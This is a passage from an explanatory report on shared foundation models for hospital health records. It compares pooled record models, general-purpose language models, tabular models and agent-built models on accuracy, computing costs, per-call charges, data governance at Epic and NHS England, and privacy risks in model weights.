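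The Taiwanese dataset had 60 times as many records as the American one but gave about half the benefit. Adding it to the American records raised AUROC by only 0.002, about as little as pooling did in Chicago and Boston. These were all disease tasks, the kind on which Zhang's models transferred best, yet a modest amount of American data still helped more than a much larger amount from Taiwan.

Sun and colleagues also estimated how model size and training data should grow with the computing budget. The best number of parameters rose with the budget to the power 0.34, and the best number of training codes to the power 0.69, so a developer with ten times the computing should train a model 2.2 times as large on 4.9 times as many codes. A single hospital would soon run out of records, which is a reason to combine sites when building a very large model. But the benefit of size was moderate. Going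 from 160 million to 2.4 billion parameters raised the average AUROC on American patients from 0.901 to 0.922.

### Replacing shared codes with text

If translation into a common format is slow and lossy, hospitals might skip it and train the model on the words in their records. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, tried this on seven public datasets, four from the United States and one each from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They turned each event into a line of text, used a language model to translate the Dutch and German words into English, and trained one model on all seven datasets. For comparison, they trained models that use codes or 48 variables matched by hand across the datasets.

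Averaged over the seven datasets, pooling lowered the hand-matched model's AUROC from 0.780 to 0.774 and raised the best text model's from 0.776 to 0.788. The text model improved at every site. Hur and colleagues argue that hand-matching keeps only what all hospitals record, which gives a pooled model little extra to learn from, whereas text retains each hospital's full detail. The gains are small, however, and the best pooled text model beat the best single-site model by only 0.008. Translation made little difference, since the pooled text model scored 0.784 without it.

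When models were moved between hospitals and each was fine-tuned on 10% of the new hospital's data, the text model and the hand-matched model performed about equally well. The benefit of text for a newly joining hospital was therefore that it didn't need to match variables by hand, which lowers its cost of preparing records.

### What travels, and which hospitals need it

These studies suggest that knowledge of how diseases progress transfers best between hospitals. Heart failure leads to similar complications everywhere, and models trained in Taiwan could use this to predict disease in American patients from a handful of labels. Decisions about beds, discharge and which tests to order vary more between hospitals. Outcomes such as death in hospital and length of stay depend on both, so a model that predicts them can start from a shared base but should have local training where possible. The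 difference is a matter of degree, since Taiwanese records had modest value for predicting disease in American patients.

The 3,000-stay crossover suggests which hospitals would gain most from a shared model. The University of Chicago contributed 22,000 eligible stays over seven years, or about 3,000 a year. A hospital with a tenth of that volume would need about ten years to collect 3,000, and treatments and coding would change in that time. For that hospital, or for a newly opened unit, a shared model is likely to be better than anything it could pretrain alone. A large academic centre can expect to gain perhaps 0.01 of AUROC from other hospitals' records, and may reasonably decide this is not worth a year of translation work.

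Small hospitals also have to pay to translate their record system's codes for the shared model, often with fewer engineers to do the work. They therefore have the strongest reason to join when someone else has already mapped those codes, or when the model can work from text.

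## General-purpose language models as the shared base

Hur and colleagues' text model means a new hospital doesn't have to match codes, but somebody still had to train it on medical records. General-purpose language models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT have already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, some of it medical. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A hospital can download some of these models and rent others. If one of them could predict readmission from a written-out record, the hospital would not need a base model trained on medical records, and the pretraining cost *F* in the break-even formula would fall to zero.

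### Three ways to use a language model

All three methods start by turning the record into text. For the fictional 71-year-old woman, the text might be "Emergency visit; shortness of breath; chest X-ray; heart failure; furosemide 40 mg tablet", with each code replaced by its official description.

The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to add a question to the patient's record, such as whether the patient will return within 30 days, and ask for a yes or no. This is called zero-shot prediction because the model gets no labelled examples. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the hospital can compare the probabilities of the two answers. If "Yes" gets 0.12 and "No" gets 0.28, the estimated risk is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28), or 0.30.

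The second way is to use, instead of the model's answer, the list of numbers it computes internally for the record. The hospital then fits a task head to these numbers, as it would with the frozen Stanford model.

The third is to fine-tune the model on medical records. Most teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices *W*₀ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

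*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their width and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but with *r* = 16 the correction has about 131,000 numbers to train, under 1% as many.

### Fine-tuning on medical records

In *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to predict the next event in a patient's timeline. They trained on private records of 1.2 million patients, most of whom had cancer, using 32 Nvidia H100 chips. They then froze the models and fitted task heads.

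They claim in their abstract an AUROC 4.6% higher than that of specialised record models, but their results for individual diseases are much weaker. They tested predictions of six new diagnoses on EHRSHOT, the public benchmark of Stanford patients that Zhang also used. The largest fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the Stanford base model on three diagnoses and gradient boosting on two. Its AUROC averaged 0.692 over the six, compared with 0.707 for the Stanford model and 0.749 for a simple logistic regression on code counts. The test favoured the Stanford model, which had been trained on patients from the same hospital, but the regression had no such advantage.

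Fine-tuning improved predictions of cancer survival. Chen and colleagues measured this with the concordance index, which is the chance that a model correctly ranks two patients by how long they live. With 100 labelled patients, the fine-tuned model scored 0.577 and a general language model scored 0.546. With 20,000, the scores were 0.810 and 0.801.

A later study had better results with a smaller budget. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) adapted Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to the Boston data. They continued its pretraining on the written-out records of about 292,000 patients, then fine-tuned it for each task. The table gives AUROCs.

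| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.793 | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.708 |
| Stanford model, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Record model trained in Boston | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
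| Mistral-7B, adapted, codes only | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Mistral-7B, adapted, full text | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

The adapted language model performed best on every task, but it led the record model trained in Boston by only 0.010 to 0.021. The other comparisons overstate its advantage, because the boosting model used code counts without laboratory values, and the Stanford model lost about a fifth of the events in translation and could take in only 496 codes.

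The gain evidently came from what the model had learned about the words in the descriptions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced each description with an arbitrary code and kept everything else the same (the "codes only" row), the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. This matches the *PORTER* finding that the meaning of a code matters when a model moves to new data.

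The approach also works where no code mapping exists. Gupta and colleagues tried to predict pancreatic cancer from British general-practice records with more than 241,000 distinct codes. They found no mapping from these codes to the Stanford model's vocabulary, so they could not run that model. Mistral needed only the codes' descriptions, and it performed best among the models they could run.

Adapting Mistral took 85 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, plus 26 hours for the intensive-care mortality task. The corresponding stages for the Boston record model took 96 and 16 hours. At an assumed $4 an hour, the language model would cost about $340 for the shared stage and $100 for each task. Computing cost is therefore no reason to prefer either model. In this study, the language model replaced the Stanford model as a starting point, but the hospital still needs a large set of its own records for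 continued pretraining.

### Fitting a task head to an unchanged model

A hospital that cannot fine-tune can use the second method. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* tested it on 15 EHRSHOT tasks with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a version of Qwen that turns text into a list of numbers. The average AUROC was 0.769, the same as for the Stanford model. Gradient boosting on code counts, with laboratory values and time periods added, scored 0.777. Combining the Qwen and Stanford outputs raised the score to 0.788, so each contained predictive information that the other lacked.

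The language model, Qwen, did better outside Stanford. On 387,464 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database, it scored 0.751, compared with 0.736 for the Stanford model and 0.708 for boosting. Only 16% of the British codes had a match in the Stanford vocabulary. Qwen scored 0.743 when given only those codes, which suggests that about half of its lead over the Stanford model came from using the whole record.

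Qwen's main drawback was its speed. It took almost 22 hours to process the EHRSHOT records, compared with six minutes for the Stanford model. Smaller versions of Qwen were less accurate, at 0.759 with 4 billion parameters and 0.727 with 0.6 billion.

In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025), Gao, Wolpin and colleagues tried a variation in which a language model summarised each record and a small text classifier made the prediction from the summary. Across eight EHRSHOT tasks, models based on code counts had the best AUROC on five and the summary method had the best on three. The Stanford model was best on none, even though the patients came from its home hospital. The language models had 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so a newer model might write more useful summaries.

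### Asking larger and newer models directly

Zero-shot prediction would save a hospital the most because it needs no training labels, but size alone does not make a model accurate at it. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, on Boston records. It scored 0.827 on death in hospital, 0.639 on long stays and 0.527 on readmission, while gradient boosting scored 0.953, 0.862 and 0.776. Prompting Llama to reason step by step first lowered its scores on all three tasks.

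Some general-purpose models have done better at predicting death. *MedJev* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for death in hospital from a zero-shot model built on Qwen3.5-9B, and concludes that trained models do better on outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. But its gradient boosting model led by only 0.012 on readmission, which is within the margin of error. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) tested a language-model agent, Cedar, against models trained on 2,239 Boston patients. Cedar was best at predicting death within a year of discharge but trailed the best trained model by 0.041 on readmission. Each test had only 250 patients, so these rankings are uncertain, but they fit Zhang's results, in which knowledge of disease transferred better than knowledge of hospital routines.

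OpenAI's commercial models have had the same problem. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared zero-shot GPT-5.1 with GRU-D, an older neural network designed for irregular measurements. GPT-5.1's area under the precision-recall curve was 7.0 points lower on one intensive-care dataset and 47.3 points lower on another, which concerns sepsis. In the same research, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b was poorly calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.239, so its predicted risks were off by about 24 percentage points on average.

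*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw et al., 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6-Sol on cancer survival. For prostate cancer in one group of patients, its predictions were off by 5.5 years on average, compared with 6.6 years for a random survival forest, a standard method trained on that group. But the forest ranked patients better for every cancer type in both groups. For the same prostate patients, its concordance index was 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A model that can estimate how long such patients usually live may help answer one patient's question, but it is less useful to a hospital that must rank patients to choose which 50 to phone.

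### Pretrained models for tables

A hospital that already has a table of code counts can use TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables instead of text or medical records. The hospital still needs labelled patients, which it gives to the model together with the new patients. TabPFN then predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass, without training or tuning for the task.

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) found that tabular foundation models ranked high on 12 small and medium-sized clinical datasets. On the much larger Boston and eICU intensive-care data, they fell behind gradient boosting unless the researchers trained an extra component to choose which past patients to show the model. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports similar results for the newer TabPFN-3, which scored higher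 than boosting on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828) and a heart dataset (0.901 to 0.885), but lower on the Boston data (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792). These models therefore look most useful for a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients and a short list of well-chosen variables.

### Agents that build the bespoke model

A language model can also write the code for a separate model that makes the predictions. *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026) describes using Gemini 2.0 Flash to design input variables for gradient boosting. This approach had the best average AUROC on seven of eight tasks. The hospital pays for the language model only during development.

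Newer agents can build an entire model from patient records and labels. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on this task for six EHRSHOT diagnoses. An agent passed a task if its model at least matched a human-designed gradient boosting model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all six, at an average cost of $10.16 and 35 minutes per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed five, at $0.92 and 20 minutes per task, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed five at $0.58 per task. Each agent had one attempt per task.

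This result could weaken the economic case for every kind of base model, because sharing saves less when bespoke models are cheaper to build. If agents halved the $120,000 building cost in the earlier example and left the adaptation cost unchanged, the break-even would rise from 2.5 tasks to 250,000 / 40,000, or about 6. The benchmark does not show how far building costs will fall in practice, because its agents received data that researchers had already extracted and labelled, and those steps account for much of what a hospital spends on building a model.

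### Fixed costs and charges per call

Unlike a record model, a rented language model costs little to set up and a lot to use. Vendors charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text the customer sends. In August 2025, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1. Prices change often, so the ratios between the costs below matter more than the amounts.

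A large hospital group that scored each of its 200,000 yearly admissions once, from 8,000 tokens of text, would send the model 1.6 billion tokens a year, at a cost of $3,200. One-word answers would add almost nothing to that.

| What the group asks for | Tokens sent per year | Tokens written per year | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per admission, 8,000 tokens | 1.6 billion | negligible | $3,200 |
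| The same, from 12,800 tokens | 2.56 billion | negligible | $5,120 |
| The first option, with 2,000 tokens of written reasoning | 1.6 billion | 0.4 billion | $6,400 |
| A score every day of a five-day stay | 8 billion | negligible | $16,000 |
| A score every hour of a five-day stay | 192 billion | negligible | $384,000 |
| Ten separate hourly scores | 1,920 billion | negligible | $3,840,000 |

How often a model scores each patient affects cost much more than the length of the record does. Shin and Kim found that records of Boston admissions averaged 4,700 tokens for the first 24 hours and 12,800 for the full stay. One admission in ten exceeded 48,000 tokens, but the total bill depends on the average. A sepsis alert needs frequent updates, while a readmission score needs only one calculation, at discharge.

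At 1.6 cents per call, the group could make 6.25 million calls for $100,000, each site's share of pretraining in the earlier example. It would take 31 years to make that many calls if it scored every admission once, but only about three months if it scored hourly.

Computing for a downloaded language model costs less than renting one but more than running the Stanford model. Gupta and colleagues' adapted Mistral took 0.3 seconds per patient, so 24 million hourly scores would need about 2,000 hours on one chip. At the assumed $4 an hour, that is about $8,000, compared with $384,000 for renting. The Stanford model took 0.004 seconds per patient and would finish in 27 hours. The hospital would also need engineers to keep the downloaded model running, and one engineer's salary would be many times the computing bill.

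A hospital can pay little to use a language model for a modest application. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that three hospitals in Taiwan paid about $6,400 in total for a language model that drafted nurses' handover notes from October to December 2024. For uses like this, validation and integration will cost far more than calls to the model.

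### Michigan's billing study

The University of Michigan's experience shows how the charges can grow. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 with Clinical-BigBird for the hospital's billing work, in which staff read clinical notes and assign diagnosis codes. Clinical-BigBird is a much smaller text model that the hospital had trained separately for each group of codes.

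The test used 2,970 notes from 191 patients. For chronic kidney disease, BigBird was right on 95.1% of notes and GPT-4 on 89.0%. For heart failure, BigBird was right on 94.7% and GPT-4 on 75.4%. Both models found about 93% of the heart failure notes, but 69% of the notes GPT-4 flagged had a heart failure code, compared with 96% for BigBird. BigBird finished each task in two minutes, while GPT-4 took four hours for one and six for the other.

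Burns and colleagues then estimated what the hospital would pay if GPT replaced its existing models in four areas of billing. At GPT-4.1's prices, the total was $4.6 million a year. About 90% of this came from one area, where the hospital checks 2,200 notes a day against 1,000 groups of codes. Asking a separate question for each group takes 2.2 million calls a day. Each call has 3,365 input tokens and 100 output tokens and costs three-quarters of a cent. Over 251 working days, that comes to $4.16 million.

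Asking about 50 groups in each call would cut the $4.16 million bill to about $83,000 if the prompt stayed the same length. *Artificial Intelligence Moves Health Care From Reactive Risk Transfer* cites a more cautious estimate that grouping tasks can cut running costs by up to 17 times. Burns and colleagues warn that accuracy falls as the number of questions grows, and that even larger models deteriorate at around 50 tasks.

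The study provides strong evidence against paying for millions of separate calls, but weaker evidence for building models locally. The test notes came from the same dataset the hospital used to develop BigBird, so BigBird may have learned from other notes about the same patients. It also learned from 95,000 to 150,000 notes for each condition, with labels that billing staff had already produced. The cost estimate covers only the vendor's usage charges and leaves out what Michigan spent on developing and maintaining its own models. Burns and colleagues estimate that a staff member costs over $100,000 a year and a server over $200,000, and they acknowledge that renting may be cheaper for a hospital that would otherwise have to develop its own language model.

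Newer models clearly change the prices, but it is less certain that they change the ranking. The annual total drops to $115,000 at the study's lowest price, for GPT-4.1 nano with delayed processing, but Burns and colleagues did not test that model's accuracy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors would probably make fewer mistakes in deciding whether a note describes heart failure. However, *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, lightly fine-tuned on hospital notes, slightly outperformed GPT-5 at predicting later events. A hospital with many labels and a heavy workload therefore still has good reason to train a small model, and an agent may now be able to write much of the code.

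### Privacy terms and forced updates

Renting a model also means sending patients' records to somebody else's computers. Michigan used GPT-4 under a university-wide licence, through a private cloud service that met the requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but its information security team still capped the experiment at 3,000 notes. Burns and colleagues add that a hospital may lack permission to fine-tune a commercial model on patient data, and that a fine-tuned model can leak data it was trained on. Shin and Kim avoided sending records elsewhere by running every language model on their own servers. Open weights make this possible, though the hospital then has to secure and maintain the servers itself.

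A rented model can also change after the hospital has validated it, because vendors release new versions and withdraw old ones on their own schedules. A newer version may be better overall but worse at the task the hospital cares about. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6-sol completed 31 of 75 tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6-sol, completed 26, but on the ten tasks that involved correcting chest X-ray reports, the newer model completed four and the older one six. Ten tasks are too few to prove that the newer model is worse at this, so a hospital would have to run its own test to find out.

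Updating to a better model can still disrupt a working system. If the new version gives slightly higher probabilities, the old cut-off will produce more alerts. Any task heads need refitting too, as they would with a new version of a record model. Predictions also vary somewhat even without an update, because some settings are hidden. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues could not control how GPT-5.6-Sol chose its words, and repeated runs for the same patient gave survival predictions with a typical spread of 0.23 years.

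Repeating the validation after a forced update could easily cost more than the model calls. If repeating it for one task costs a tenth of the $217,000 that Duke spent on validating and integrating its kidney model, a hospital group with ten prediction tasks would pay $217,000 for each forced update. Scoring every admission once on all ten tasks would cost $32,000 a year. The vendor would also have to give enough notice for a new silent trial. A hospital that downloads the model can keep using the old version until the trial is over.

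## Who controls the shared model and how the gains are divided

The fifth premise in the case for sharing is that hospitals can obtain the base model and adapt it. The Stanford model met this condition in Toronto and Boston. Epic and a research project inside the English health service have since built larger base models, but neither has published the parameters. A hospital therefore needs the owner's permission to use these models, and the owner can charge for it.

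### What Epic needed to train Curiosity

Epic trains its Curiosity models on Cosmos, a collection of patient records from health systems that use Epic's software, with names and other direct identifiers removed. When Waxler and colleagues described the first series, which Epic then called Comet, Cosmos covered 310 health systems, 16.3 billion encounters and more than 300 million patients. If a patient has visited several systems, Epic merges their records into one timeline.

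Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe the successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion in the largest earlier model. They trained it on the timelines of 172 million of the Cosmos patients, which total 289 billion tokens, or about 1,685 per patient. Each token is a coded event or part of one. An order for low-dose aspirin, for example, takes three tokens for the drug and up to three more for its form, dose and frequency.

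In the first of two training stages, the model processed 320 billion tokens, slightly more than one pass through the data, in windows of 8,192 tokens. The team then doubled the window to fit more of each patient's history and trained on another 435.6 billion tokens. The two stages took about 3.12 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

Suppose a modern GPU, the type of chip used for this work, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of an Nvidia H100's rated speed. Then

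3.12 × 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 21,700 GPU-hours

Thirty chips would finish in a month. That would cost about $87,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 at $2. The earlier 1-billion-parameter model would have cost about $39,000 at $4.

These sums cover only the training that produced the final model. The team also trained many small models to find the best size, but those were cheap. The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about seven hours on one chip, so a hundred of them would add only 3% to the total. Mistakes at full size cost more. To lengthen the context window, the team first tried a technique called YaRN that had worked on smaller models. At 4.3 billion parameters, it made the model leave out the tokens that mark the end of a hospital stay. This spoiled predictions of length of stay, so the team had to switch methods. One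 full repeat of the second stage would cost about $55,000.

Salaries almost certainly cost more than chips. Eleven of the paper's 17 authors work at Epic. If each spent half a year on the model, at $250,000 a year including overheads, their time cost about $1.4 million. On that guess, pretraining cost less than $5,000 for each of the 310 health systems, compared with the $100,000 per site assumed in the earlier break-even example. The cost of pretraining will account for little of whatever Epic eventually charges for Curiosity.

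### Why one hospital's records support only a small model

For any computing budget there is a best model size. A larger model gets too little training before the budget runs out, and a smaller one cannot make full use of the tokens it processes. Nagarathnam and colleagues put the best ratio at about 75 training tokens per parameter, which gave them a model of 4.3 billion parameters for 320 billion tokens.

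A single hospital group has far less data. *TWICE* (2026) mentions DT-Transformer, a model trained on data from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a large group in Boston. The table applies the Curiosity figures of 1,685 tokens per patient and 75 tokens per parameter to a group of that size and to a smaller hospital.

| Patients | Tokens | Parameters the tokens support |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170 million | 2.2 million |
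| 1.7 million | 2.9 billion | 38 million |
| 172 million (Curiosity's training set) | 289 billion | 3.9 billion |

A group with 1.7 million patients could support a model of 38 million parameters, less than 1% the size of Curiosity. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token by the usual rule of thumb, so this model would need roughly half an hour on one GPU, for about $2. The number of patient records would limit the model's size long before the cost of chips did.

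The ratio describes the most efficient use of computing, but a hospital can still train a larger model by going through its records many times and accepting the waste. The local SickKids model had 141 million parameters and was trained on only 100 million events, yet it matched the adapted Stanford model.

The ratio also depends on how the developers encode the records. It was about 1,000 tokens per parameter for the first Curiosity series, which would leave the Boston group with fewer than 3 million parameters. Nagarathnam and colleagues credit the drop to better training settings and to a data loader that shuffles the records more thoroughly, but they also changed the encoding. The new version sorts each laboratory result into one of 30 ranges instead of 10, and adds vital signs, drug doses and a separate marker for when staff took a sample. More detailed tokens may give a model more to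 learn, and so support more parameters. The published comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Sun and colleagues found that training tokens should grow much faster than parameters as the budget rises, but in the new Curiosity analysis the two grew at nearly the same rate. A hospital should therefore test the figure of 75 on its own encoding before applying it.

Under either ratio, the scarce input is a very large number of patient records in one format, together with permission to use them in one place. Epic had an unusual advantage because everyone who contributes to Cosmos already uses its software. Ellershaw, a University College London researcher on the English project's model, describes the obstacle there as getting access to computing and to records at scale together. Chips were easy to rent elsewhere, but the records could not be moved to them, so the team had to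 set up the first cluster of several GPUs inside NHS England's secure data environment.

### What Curiosity predicts well

Curiosity predicts by simulating patients' futures, without task heads. In a test on 10,000 adult hospital stays, its AUROC for readmission within 30 days was 0.799, against 0.772 for its predecessor and 0.719 for a model trained specifically for the task. Curiosity's typical error in predicting laboratory values after a change of medication was 18% to 46% lower than its predecessor's. Unlike its predecessor, it can also predict deaths, with an AUROC of 0.942 for death within 30 days of admission.

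Other gains were small. For five of six diseases in adults, the new model's AUROC was 0.2% to 1.9% higher than its predecessor's, and for asthma it was 1.7% lower. The predecessor did not always beat task-specific models either. Waxler and colleagues found that it trailed those models on every diagnosis tested in patients with high levels of cholesterol or other blood fats, and could not explain why. For patients with high blood pressure, it matched or beat them on 6 of 10 tasks.

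Epic's team held back a tenth of the patients for testing, but the training data included other patients from the same health systems. The scores therefore describe what a member of Cosmos might expect and do not measure the cross-site penalty for an outsider. The team also discarded simulations that never reached the end of the prediction period. These were most common for patients with dense records, who tend to be the sickest.

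Nagarathnam and colleagues write that several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible, including tests of calibration at each site. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, made a bolder claim in August, telling customers that Curiosity could present possible answers for a patient even where no published study exists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). This is fair for forecasts but risky for treatment choices, because patients who received a drug may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Nagarathnam and colleagues also warn that predicting what follows a change of treatment does not measure its effect.

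Simulation also makes Curiosity more expensive to run than a frozen model with a task head. A readmission estimate can take 80 simulations of up to 1,500 tokens each. If a GPU generates tokens at a tenth of the speed at which it processes them in training, each estimate takes about 26 seconds. A group that scores 200,000 admissions a year, once each, would then spend about $6,000 a year. Scoring every hour would cost 120 times as much.

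### Three forms of access

| | Stanford's CLMBR-T-base | Epic's Curiosity | Foresight in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in training data | 2.57 million | 172 million | 57 million |
| Who can use it | Anyone who accepts the licence | Researchers at health systems that contribute to Cosmos | Approved researchers, before the pause |
| What a hospital gives in return | Compliance with the licence | Its patients' records | Nothing, as the health service already holds the records |
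| Position in late 2026 | Available | Hospital release planned for March 2027 | On hold since June 2025, as far as public accounts show |

A hospital that downloads the Stanford model's weights gets the most control. It can run the model on its own servers, continue pretraining, and keep a validated version for as long as it likes. But it gets no support. The training records end in 2022, and nobody has a duty to update them.

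Open weights still come with a licence, and research groups often release medical models for non-commercial use only. Such a licence would clearly allow a study like the one in Toronto and Boston but would rule out a vendor's product. Lawyers could argue over whether it allows a private hospital to use the scores to fill its clinics. A hospital should read the terms before it spends a year translating its records into the model's vocabulary.

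**Access for members.** Only health systems that contribute to Cosmos can use its data and the applications built on them, according to Waxler and colleagues. Epic opened the Curiosity models to the Cosmos research community in February 2026, along with tools for viewing simulated timelines, according to its *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). By August, Fierce Healthcare reported, 20 organisations were validating Curiosity, and Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027 for any organisation that contributes to Cosmos.

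This could save a member a great deal. Its records are already in the right format, and the results could appear in software its clinicians use all day. But the member would depend on Epic for the model, the record system and the update schedule. Epic has not announced a way to download the parameters, so a member could not count on being able to continue the pretraining itself or move the model to another vendor's system. Epic holds 43.7% of the US market for acute-care record systems, and a hospital would be reluctant to replace its record system over a disagreement about one model.

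Participants elect the council that governs Cosmos, which gives hospitals some collective voice. The council clearly has authority over the data, but it is much less clear whether it could also set a price for Curiosity or insist that Epic keep an old version running until a hospital had validated the new one.

Foresight is the obvious test of whether a health service could provide a base model itself. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on more than 10 billion events from the records of about 57 million people in England, dated November 2018 to December 2023. Everything stayed inside the secure data environment, where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing and had no access to the data or the model. NIHR Maudsley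 BRC (2025), a London research centre, said both remained under strict NHS control.

Public control of Foresight did not give hospitals access to it. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a presentation by the Foresight team, notes that the model and its predictions had to stay in the secure environment under a single data-sharing agreement, and that the data were available only for research related to COVID-19. Under those terms, no ward could have used Foresight to predict readmissions, however accurate it was.

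Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that the project's researchers were training an AI model on family doctors' data collected for COVID-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, but maintained that an advisory group of family doctors had reviewed the agreement. medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for patient confidentiality, denied this in a complaint to the regulator. It also objected that about 16 universities were legally responsible for the data while a senior figure from a different university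 made the decisions.

More than a year later the project had apparently not restarted. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the researchers had not asked to take any results out of the environment before the pause, and that nobody has submitted the project for approval since. medConfidential is a determined critic, so its account would be stronger with confirmation from NHS England. It is undisputed that the argument was about permission to use the records and hardly about accuracy.

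### What weights can reveal about patients

Epic and NHS England both have a non-financial reason to keep model parameters private. A model learns general patterns from common sequences of events during pretraining, but if it processes an unusual patient's record several times, its parameters may come to encode that patient's own sequence, which researchers call memorisation.

Someone with the weights could exploit this in two ways. If they knew part of a person's history, such as the year of birth and an operation, they could enter it and see whether the model continued it with suspiciously high confidence. If they had a complete record, they could test whether the patient was in the training data. Curiosity's designers aimed for an average penalty of about 1.0 per token, or a probability of roughly 37% for the token that actually came next. If a model gave every token in one person's 40-token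 history a probability of 90%, it had almost certainly processed that history before. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, this alone would reveal that the person had been a patient there.

Removing names does not prevent either attack, because a long list of dated diagnoses can be unique to one person. ZME Science quotes Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as acknowledging that with data this rich, nobody can be completely certain that a person could not be identified. Chapman was talking about the records, but medConfidential argues that very large models also embed patient data in their weights in a way that no one can check. Its argument is about how such models work and does not include a measurement of what Foresight's weights would disclose.

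A model's size, training and encoding all affect the risk. Curiosity has about 25 parameters for each training patient and the Stanford model about 55, so neither could store everybody's record, though either could store some. The first 1-billion-parameter Curiosity model made about 11 passes through its data and the new one fewer than three, which should reduce memorisation. The encoding also hides some rare facts. For example, a procedure gets a token only if it occurs at least 10,000 times in the data. Epic's team presumably chose such thresholds mainly to keep the vocabulary manageable, but they also make patients harder to identify.

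Developers can reduce the risk further by limiting how much any one patient's data can change the model's weights and adding random noise during training, an approach called differential privacy. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, probably most of all for rare diseases. Federated training does not remove the risk, because the hospitals still share the weights.

A maker that releases a model openly cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a better attack. An organisation that hosts the model instead can limit and log queries, and shut the service down. Secure research environments rely on staff to check each result before it leaves, which works for a table of averages but not for a model file of several billion numbers. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, lists two projects on this problem, one on semi-automated checks of outputs and another on guidelines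 for AI models that researchers want to take out of secure environments.

medConfidential proposes that the model should stay inside for good, and that only new medical knowledge should come out, such as which types of patient benefit from a drug. This would suit research quite well. It would not give a hospital a risk score before morning rounds. For that, either the weights have to come to the hospital or the hospital's current records have to go to the weights, where they need protection of their own. A possible compromise is to release the weights only to named hospitals that sign an agreement. But this brings back the question of who decides which hospitals qualify.

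### Bargaining over the gains

If the maker lets hospitals use its model, the two sides still have to divide the gains. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses this as a three-step game between a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it.

1. The maker and the adapter agree that the maker will keep a share *d* of the revenue.
2. The maker brings the model to a performance level *x*, at a cost of *c*₀*x*².
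3. The adapter raises performance by a further *y*, at a cost of *c*₁*y*².

Revenue equals total performance, *x* + *y*. The squares mean that each improvement costs more than the one before. The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive improvement is for each side.

It is easiest to solve the game backwards. In the last step, the adapter's profit is

(1 − *d*)(*x* + *y*) − *c*₁*y*²

Raising *y* slightly earns the adapter 1 − *d* per unit and costs it 2*c*₁*y* per unit, so it stops when the two are equal, at *y* = (1 − *d*)/(2*c*₁). The maker can work this out in advance. Its profit is *d*(*x* + *y*) − *c*₀*x*², and the same reasoning gives *x* = *d*/(2*c*₀). Each side therefore invests in proportion to the share it will receive.

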